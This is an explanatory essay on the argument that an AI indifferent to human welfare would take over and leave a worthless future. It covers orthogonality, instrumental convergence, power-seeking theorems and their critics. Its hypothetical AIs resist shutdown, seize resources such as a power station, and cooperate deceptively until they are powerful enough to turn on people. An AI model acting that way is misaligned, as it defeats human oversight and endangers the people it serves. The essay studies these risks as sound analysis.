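# Would an advanced AI indifferent to human welfare destroy most of what makes human life good?

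## What the claim says and what it rests on

Artificial superintelligence usually means an AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Nobody has built such an AI, but the leading AI companies aim to build AI that can do anything a human can, and some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. AI alignment is the study of how to make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of the oldest worries in the field is that a system could turn out to be enormously capable but not have human welfare among its goals.

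Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on this problem. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals" and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Jakub Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

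These are two different claims. The 2009 sentence is about how valuable the future will be, without reference to anyone dying. The 2025 sentence is about death, and leaves open what the future would be worth afterwards. Yudkowsky believes both, but an argument that refutes one may not affect the other.

### Indifference and the paperclip maximiser

An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, positive or negative, among the things it wants for their own sake. Wanting, in this sense, doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as wanting to win. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses a similar standard, under which an AI has a goal if it keeps steering the world towards a particular long-term outcome, whatever obstacles come up.

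The phrase "for their own sake" matters just as much. Philosophers call a thing wanted for itself a final goal, and a thing wanted only as a means an instrumental goal. An indifferent AI could treat people very well for years because it needed them, or because they would otherwise switch it off, so good conduct alone doesn't show whether an AI is indifferent. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It cooperates with humanity for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, and changes its behaviour as soon as it expects more decimals from destroying humanity.

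The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team makes a bad mistake in designing an AI's goals and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom chose paperclips because they are arbitrary, and later writers use tiny titanium cubes or grains of sand for the same purpose.

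The example does show that an AI can be lethal without being hostile. Yudkowsky sent a list of premises to the economist Bryan Caplan, who published it with replies (Caplan 2016). One premise is that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate you, but you consist of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving you alive means "foregone paperclips". MIRI compares the AI to builders, who bear no grudge against the crabgrass on a construction site. An AI that hated people would instead give their welfare negative weight, and might well keep some of them alive to hurt them.

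An AI indifferent to human welfare would not necessarily leave us alone, because it would place no value on sparing us. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such an AI would harvest both the sun and the Earth's living things for energy. Although the sun has more energy, the AI would still harvest the living things if they yielded more energy than it took to extract it.

### The premises

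Yudkowsky has set out the argument in several ways over the years. Put so that it covers both the deaths and the worth of the future, it comes to five premises:

1. Someone builds an AI powerful enough to take over the world if it tried.
2. An AI that powerful could have almost any final goal.
3. Most final goals give it reason to take resources that people need.
4. Little of what people value lasts unless something with power wants it to.
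5. The methods developers use to train AI do not reliably produce that want.

**Powerful AI.** In this debate, a takeover means that AIs gain effectively all power against their builders' wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when an AI capable of this will arrive, but are confident that one will. Kraus lists their reasons: some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, AI could automate the research that leads to better AI, and no law of physics requires silicon minds to be less capable than biological ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity would lose the fight, much as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would lose to a modern army. This is a separate claim that the premise includes without stating it. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power.

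The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. "Intelligence" here means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It doesn't include wisdom in the everyday sense, which many people would take to include kindness. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely, and Bostrom points out that it doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whichever goal one likes.

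**Taking resources.** Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to seek resources, survival and power. An AI whose goal is to count sand and an AI whose goal is to prove theorems will both do better if they continue to exist, if nobody alters their goals, and if they have more energy, matter and computing power. This can apply even to modest goals. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI has a reason to continue as long as it loses nothing by getting the resources and has no better use for them.

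The remark about atoms (in MIRI's version, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else") is perhaps a misleading summary of how an indifferent AI could threaten people, since it sounds as though the AI is after the carbon in our bodies. MIRI's fuller account gives more weight to what people live on, such as air, sunlight, water and food, which are matter or energy with other uses. People are also possible rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And fast industrial growth on Earth could produce enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable, even if no human or machine intended it.

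On Yudkowsky's view, good things exist "because a goal system that values them takes action to create them". Friendship and music, for example, exist because people want them. If the only agent with power wants something else, they will survive only where they happen to be the most efficient means to that other thing, which will be rare. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this argument to consciousness. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, played chess well without feeling pleasure or pain, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess (their word) that a superintelligence could likewise run the universe without consciousness. Yudkowsky also argues for value fragility, the claim that strongly optimising even slightly wrong values yields a future of little or no worth.

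**Training.** The claims so far don't rule out a good outcome, because "could have any goal" includes good goals. Caplan objected in 2016 that AIs being "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either, and that the argument needed a premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. The claim about training is meant to supply that premise. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. According to MIRI, this tends to leave the system with proxies, which are goals that only partly match the intended ones. MIRI's usual comparison is the human taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. This makes the paperclip story out of date in one respect, because Bostrom's programmers specified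 a goal badly, whereas MIRI thinks today's developers cannot reliably install any goal they choose, good or bad.

The premises do not all support the same conclusion. The claim that everyone dies depends on the AI being able to win, wanting resources people need, and not having been successfully trained to care whether people live. The claim that the future is worth almost nothing depends mostly on the premise that nothing good lasts unless it is wanted. Someone could reject that premise because they think consciousness and joy arise easily and naturally in any advanced mind, and the deaths would still follow.

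### Three AIs and two losses

There are at least three kinds of AI that lack human values, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as the same.

The paperclip maximiser is an example of a wholly indifferent AI. A near miss is an AI whose goals resemble human values but omit or misweigh some of them. Bostrom described this case in 2003, when he warned of a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but that has lost things essential to human flourishing. In a stark version from Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI values only happiness and fills the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. A slightly caring AI has a very small but real preference that existing people survive or get what they want, though it might be a paperclip maximiser in every other respect.

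Yudkowsky's 2009 sentence covers more than indifferent AI. He holds that a future needs *detailed, reliable* inheritance from human morals to have much worth, so the sentence applies to an AI whose values are nearly human as well as to a paperclip maximiser. Someone could agree that a wholly indifferent AI would leave a worthless future and still reject the sentence because they think a rough copy of human values would be good enough.

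The claim also involves two separate losses. One is the loss of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The other is the loss of long-run value, meaning everything that civilisation from Earth could do with the resources it could reach over cosmic time. The expansion of the universe and the speed of light limit those resources to at most a few billion galaxies.

Someone might expect a slightly caring AI to set the Earth aside as a sort of nature reserve, where people live long and comfortable lives, while it turns every other star it can reach into machinery that nobody enjoys. This person denies the first loss but expects almost all of the second. The reverse combination, or something close to it, also has defenders. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, given that humans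 need not be "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the remark to disagree with it in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their supplement.

### Valuable by whose standard?

The claim that a universe of paperclips is worth almost nothing needs a standard of value, since a paperclip maximiser would presumably rate that universe very highly. That standard might seem to be present-day human taste, which would make the argument a kind of species chauvinism. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made a similar charge against Elon Musk, calling him a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital life.

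Yudkowsky and Soares use "valuable" "in a broad cosmopolitan sense", with room for alien civilisations whose members have nothing like human bodies or human aims. They say that a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian. In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky also accepts strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures. He asks for sentient beings who enjoy their experiences, who don't repeat the same one forever, whose satisfactions connect to something outside their own heads, and who learn, discover and choose freely.

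Complexity alone would not meet this standard. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, that nobody is there to watch.

The cosmopolitan standard still comes from humans, as Yudkowsky says. Some humans want a diverse and surprising universe, and on this view most possible minds do not. That may not satisfy anyone who thinks value doesn't depend on any particular creature's outlook. If anything, though, the broad standard makes the claim harder to defend. Showing that humans would be gone would be enough if only human lives counted, but on the cosmopolitan standard Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that whatever replaced us would probably contain little worth having, even when judged generously.

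### The parties

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI defend the claim. Bostrom, who supplied much of the vocabulary, is a more guarded ally; his 2014 book, quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". Critics dispute different parts of the argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), holds that nobody has established instrumental convergence in a form strong enough for the argument. Caplan accepted instrumental convergence in 2016 but doubted that AI would gain capability very rapidly. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, thinks alignment is much less difficult than Yudkowsky does. Others expect a takeover but doubt that it would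 kill everyone, and Sutton and Page are readier than most to accept AI successors. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do. They disagree about forecasts and mechanisms, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

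## Could a very intelligent system stay indifferent and still take everything?

The argument depends on two philosophical claims. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI could become extremely intelligent without coming to care about people. Instrumental convergence is the claim that such an AI would have a reason to take what people need. Each claim has a weak form that is fairly easy to defend and a stronger form that would support the argument much more strongly.

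### Why intelligence might not bring kindness

Bostrom begins his 2012 case for orthogonality by warning against assuming that other minds would resemble ours. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical, and their minds would be close together in the space of all possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably want food and avoid injury, because it evolved, and a social alien might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

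The positive argument is that a search for the best means can serve any end. A program that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route to a casino. Bostrom allows that a very simple mind might not have room for very complicated goals, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But neither exception implies that a superintelligence would have to be kind.

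An AI intelligent enough to work out what is right might still not want to do it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, an AI could know every truth about ethics and not be moved by any of them. Bostrom's argument draws support from this view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its design might even be so alien that it has nothing like what we call beliefs and desires.

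Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Skill at planning is enough to make an AI powerful, whether or not its goals are rational.

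All of this is about which minds could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a motte-and-bailey, which means relying on a claim that is hard to defend but retreating to an easier one when challenged. The easier claim is that a hostile or indifferent superintelligence is possible, and the harder one is that it's likely. The charge has some basis in Bostrom's paper, where he also asserts that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support this engineering claim, which seemed natural when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals in code but is much less obvious for AIs that learn from human writing.

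### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that even the claim about possibility is flawed. They reduce the case for danger to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be outside human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only under different meanings of "intelligence". The premise about control needs general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. The premise about goals needs instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end. They conclude that the argument is invalid because it switches between the two meanings.

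They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could start to question whether it was worth doing. The danger looks doubtful if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they don't threaten us, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A chess program would become frightening only once it could reason about the world outside the game and recognize that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing its opponents would guarantee victory.

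Müller and Cannon ask why an AI capable of that step would stop there. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program AlphaGo. On the usual account, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and can plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet it apparently cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon consider the line between the thoughts it can and cannot have arbitrary.

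In a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could think about all of these things, including whether to keep its goal. But it would need some standard by which to compare that goal with another. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead still wants paperclips while it is wondering. So it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to keep the goal it has. The AI would reject the "missing" thoughts because an intelligent mind rejects claims it judges false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things equal" is false, and the AI's intelligence would help it to see that.

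The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever AI couldn't look beyond its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the dispute.

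The reply successfully answers the charge of invalidity. Finding means to ends in the real world takes a great deal of general understanding, but nothing in that understanding forces a change of final goal. The reply is weaker as a prediction, because it applies to an AI that has one definite final goal and knows what it is. Häggström doubts whether humans have final goals at all, and attributes our flexibility to confusion about what we want. An AI could be confused in the same way, and reflection might then change its goals, though not necessarily for the better. Whether a rational agent must protect its goals is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

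An AI might also change its goals in order to bargain. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip maximiser that is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had every reason to break the promise later. So it rewrites its own goal to give real weight to their wishes, and makes the change visible, because this leads to more paperclips than being switched off. It then no longer wants to kill everyone when it later becomes powerful enough to do so. This bargain works only if other people can at least partly see the AI's goals and the AI still needs their cooperation. Miller and colleagues say that the full orthogonality thesis applies to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around. An AI that gained power very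 quickly might never have a reason to make the trade.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Müller and Cannon's objection would be more reassuring if there were moral truths for a reflective AI to discover. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it's correct, a superintelligence might discover that killing people for paperclips is wrong, much as it might discover a new theorem, and give up the plan.

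Häggström points out that moral realism alone isn't enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truth, and anyone who learns it must be moved to act on it. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers disagree about each part. Hume denied the last, whereas Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would both understand morality better and be more strongly moved by it. Hume's side can point to people who sincerely judge that they ought to give more to charity but don't. Müller and Cannon reply that knowledge without motivation is itself a substantial assumption, and that an AI with no motivation at all might not be dangerous.

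That reply doesn't seem to help much, since the AI in question is motivated to make paperclips and lacks only the motivation to do what is right. Bostrom also has an answer for people who think that anyone who *fully* understands a moral truth must act on it. He argues that an AI might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still be superb at prediction and planning.

Even the complete Tall Order wouldn't guarantee that people survive. Suppose the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus suffering. Häggström notes a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book, that a superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains are not that arrangement, so we would die. By the hedonistic standard, the long-run future would still be enormously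 valuable, though someone who thinks a good life needs more than pleasure would count that future as a loss too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. As an AI reflects, it might settle on one of several stable sets of goals, more than the single set the Tall Order predicts but far fewer than orthogonality allows. Nobody has shown what those sets would be, or that any of them includes concern for people.

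### Do intelligence and values come as a package?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a different objection, that a real intelligence couldn't work at all if its knowledge were separate from its values. A bitter taste, for example, is a judgement that something is bad and also a prediction that it may be poisonous. On his account, an animal's values also determine what is relevant to it. Its eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background.

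A mind without such filters would have too many possible sequences of events to examine, which AI researchers call the frame problem. With about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns, chess alone has around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and in real life the number has no limit. Heylighen concludes that an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would never finish thinking. Just to remove obstacles, it would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and concrete rot, and then how the remedies for each affect the others. Language models avoid the problem because they learn what is relevant from human texts, and they pick up human values from the same texts. Heylighen thinks a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never propose people as raw material.

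The chess example works against the conclusion, though. Stockfish can't examine 10<sup>88</sup> sequences either, yet it beats every human player, and its only goal is to win. It judges which positions look promising for that goal. So an intelligent agent does need a filter for relevance, but the filter needn't include any concern for people. An agent also doesn't have to list every obstacle before it deals with the main ones, just as people clear forests for farmland without making such a list.

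Heylighen could answer that the world is much more open than a chessboard, and that an AI can best learn a filter for it from human writing. That may be true, but an AI could use what it learned about human values to predict people without sharing those values. Turner (2022) makes this point in a computer science doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI trying to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers. It may correctly predict that people would object, but their objection doesn't make the proof any more likely.

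Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about the AIs that companies build. If AIs that learn from human texts usually pick up human values along with human knowledge, indifferent AIs may be possible but rare. Whether they do depends on what training produces in practice, which no argument about the nature of intelligence can settle.

### From indifference to taking

If an indifferent superintelligence could exist, why would it do anything to us? The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early answer in 2008. He argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The example of the chess program that steps back from its game is also his, from a later paper that Müller and Cannon discuss.

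Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. His own list includes survival, stable goals and resources, as well as greater intelligence and better technology. He qualifies most of these. For example, an agent with good advisers may not need to be very intelligent itself, and one that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives.

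The argument that such an AI would seek resources is the most important one for the long-run future. Bostrom argues that even an AI with no rivals would have reason to gather more than it needs to run its own mind, because a single self-copying spacecraft could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Since the AI would only have to build and launch that one spacecraft, the extra resources would be worth having even if they helped only a little. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that protect it. Bostrom does not extend this argument to an AI that lacks the technology or finds that others already control the resources.

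### A worked example: the milk

An AI with a modest goal is a good test of this reasoning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or the atoms in your body, and stopping to acquire them would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

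That seems right, but the argument depends largely on "as soon as possible". Suppose the goal is instead to have a quart of milk in your fridge, with no deadline and no end date. The AI scores 1 if the milk is there and 0 if it isn't. It delivers the milk and is 99% sure of success. It can then take further precautions, such as a camera, a spare carton or a backup generator. If each one cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%, the first adds 0.009 to its expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009.

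If the AI counts each precaution as a loss of 0.0005, it takes two and stops. If it counts precautions as no loss at all, it never stops, and sooner or later it will consider guarding the fridge against people who might unplug it. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's example of an AI that makes 32 paperclips and keeps checking the count. The result depends on what the AI itself counts as a loss. An indifferent AI doesn't count harm to people, so even a gain of 0.00009 would be enough for it to take a precaution that harms them.

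The risk of failure is a reason not to try, however. Suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of keeping the milk safe and could raise this to 99.99% by seizing the local power station. If the attempt fails, the AI's owners switch it off and throw the milk away. The attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above about 99.91% (0.999 divided by 0.9999). By contrast, a paperclip maximiser might expect to make only 1% of the paperclips it could make after a takeover, and none if it tried and failed. For that system, any chance of success above 1% would make the attempt worthwhile.

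So a modest goal makes an AI much harder to tempt, as long as it could lose. It offers little protection against an AI that is practically certain to win, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If an AI's goal is modest, even slight kindness could be enough to protect people. If the milk AI gave people's safety a weight of 0.001, that would outweigh the 0.0009 it could gain from the power station.

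Designers could instead build an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It would have no reason to look for a better plan once it had found an acceptable one. But seizing the power station could also meet that threshold, and nothing in the goal rules it out.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

People can choose examples to suit either side, so some researchers have tried to prove general results. The best-known are in Turner's thesis and extend work that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. These results use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function scores each state. Turner proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to stay switched on and keep its options open.

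Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different scores can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Being off scores highest in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes scores highest in the remaining 18, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the possible reward functions. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the share would be 99%. The robot doesn't value its life in any of these cases. Staying on is optimal more often because it leads to more of the outcomes that could score highest.

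Turner's theorems extend this kind of counting to environments with certain symmetries, where the futures open to an active agent include counterparts of those open to a deactivated one. The first theorems apply to agents that choose perfectly. Later ones cover many other ways of making decisions and show that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

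The theorems don't establish how far any of this goes. Staying switched on falls far short of taking over the world. Turner says that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over, but this is a prediction rather than a proven result. "Most" here refers to all the reward functions that someone could write down. Developers don't pick one at random, and an AI trained with a reward function may not end up wanting reward.

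### Gallow's count

Gallow counts differently and gets a much weaker result. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence, Sia, will have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw. He gives each complete way the world could go a number for how much Sia wants it. Before we learn anything about Sia, we expect the same number for every world, we think each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it, and learning one world's number would give us no information about the others.

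Under these assumptions, if Sia has only two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, its desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow finds three biases, but they appear only when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices. Sia will tend to favour options that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to favour options that give it more choices later.

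The biases can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each by chance. The biases also don't clearly favour conquest. Becoming more intelligent might leave *more* to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. The bias towards having more choices later is closest to Turner's result. Gallow argues that having more choices isn't the same as having power or resources, though they may overlap in particular decisions. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

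Some of the disagreement with Turner is about what an agent may care about. According to Gallow, many formal studies describe outcomes without including which choice the agent made. Gallow includes the choice, so an AI calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world.

His random draw is strange, though, because how much Sia likes one world is unrelated to how much it likes any other. It may love a world with a trillion paperclips and hate the same world with a trillion and one. Hardly any desires drawn this way resemble ordinary goals, where similar outcomes have similar value and more of a good thing is usually better, and those are the goals that make extra resources useful. Gallow's result shows that instrumental convergence doesn't follow from rationality alone. It applies much less to AIs that people train to complete long projects, whose desires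 would presumably have more structure.

Two other papers find the thesis harder to make precise than it looks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but suspects it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusion about the danger of advanced AI.

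### Useful, wanted and worth a catastrophe

Thorstad's objection doesn't depend on how anyone counts goals. He distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

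Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second, and the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, partly because they fear failure and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

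This is a good objection to the claim that powerful AIs in general would take over, but it has less force against a wholly indifferent AI. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values things besides money, mainly the welfare of other people. An indifferent AI, by definition, gives that welfare no weight. It might still hold back because it could lose, because it is in a hurry, or because a takeover would frustrate some other preference.

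The dispute is therefore about whether developers will build such an AI. Thorstad grants that future AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, but observes that even an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To be willing to disempower humanity, an AI would have to put far too little weight on the harm, or want something else so much that the harm hardly mattered. Thorstad thinks the usual examples of training gone wrong show nothing close to this degree of misalignment. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignored the chests.

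### Possible, or the default?

The objections do little to show that destructive indifference is impossible. Ruling it out would require either the whole of the Moral Realism Tall Order and a true morality that favours keeping people alive, or a proof that nothing can be very intelligent without human-like values. Nobody has provided either. An AI would have a reason to take what people live on if it gave people no weight, had a goal that more resources would serve, and was almost sure to win. Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms don't remove that reason, because they are mostly about how many AIs would meet these conditions.

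The claim that this is the default has weaker support. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply anything about which goals are likely. Turner's theorems and Gallow's propositions do bear on likelihood, but they depend on an assumed way of counting goals, and they give different impressions because those assumptions differ. No developer chooses an AI's goals by either method. If training reliably gave AIs even a modest concern for people, it wouldn't matter that most possible goals lack it, and if training usually left them without that concern, Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't need a theorem about all possible minds to support the claim.

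Neither premise implies anything about how good the future would be after a takeover. An AI could take everything and then build something we would consider good, as hedonium would be for anyone who values only pleasure. To conclude that almost nothing of value would remain, we also have to show that human values are easy to lose and that an AI with other goals would rarely produce by accident what humans value.

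## Thought experiments that remove one human value at a time

Getting an AI's values roughly right may not be enough to make the future good. Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI shared 95% of what people care about, the future could easily be worth nothing, rather than about 95% as good as it could have been. In *Value is Fragile*, he supports this with a few short thought experiments about minds that have almost every human value but lack one.

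### The method

Each thought experiment imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality, including the standards people use to revise it, but lacks one value. This mind controls everything it can reach and makes whatever it values most. If people would find the result worthless, then the future's worth depended on the missing value.

Much of the argument depends on how strongly the AI optimises. Suppose an AI can create any of many kinds of experience with the same resources, and it scores the best kind 100 and the next best 99.9. A person with the same scores would probably choose some of each, because people like variety. An AI that gives variety no weight would never choose the second kind, since it would gain 0.1 each time it created the best kind instead and would lose nothing it cares about. So a value that is missing from the AI's goals gets no share of the future, except where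 it happens to help with something else. Researchers have built mathematical models of this effect.

Yudkowsky claims only that more than one "single blow" would destroy all value, and doesn't think every omission would. A couple of convincing examples would establish that claim, but people often draw the broader lesson that almost any small error is fatal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this lesson in *An even deeper atheism* and cites the researcher Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim himself. Carlsmith quotes him imagining an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and predicting that the value of the resulting future "falls off rapidly" as the definition mutates. The thought experiments don't establish this, because deleting boredom from a mind is a large and carefully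 chosen change, and a random mutation might do much less harm.

A paperclip maximiser obviously wouldn't aim at anything people value. These thought experiments, which each remove only one human value, give a reason to think that avoiding paperclip maximisers isn't enough. *Complexity of value* treats this as a further claim, beyond the orthogonality thesis. If the right goal were about as simple to specify as "make diamonds", building an AI that did the right thing might not be very difficult, even though paperclip maximisers could be possible.

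### No boredom

Yudkowsky's first example is a mind that has every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

He had discussed boredom at more length earlier that month in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He thinks nobody should get bored with breathing, which makes other activities possible, or with thinking, which covers an immense range of different thoughts. Boredom should apply to activities in between, such as playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers for ever. Changing the colour of a few pixels each time wouldn't make the level new, because he counts an activity as novel only if the player can still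 learn something from it.

An AI could value variety and still go wrong. If a new shade of pixel were enough to relieve its boredom, it would fill the future with what we would regard as the same game. Carlsmith similarly points out that static and the digits of pi never repeat, yet no one would want a universe of either. Getting bored too easily would also be a problem. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who never play one game long enough to get good at it.

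The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment whether Yudkowsky was describing the human concept of boredom or only his own. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want new things mainly as a sign of status. Another reader replied that even these people's lives vary a lot from year to year, and that they would find a life as repetitive as a video game unbearable. That seems right to me about people, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody in Yudkowsky's example is bored.

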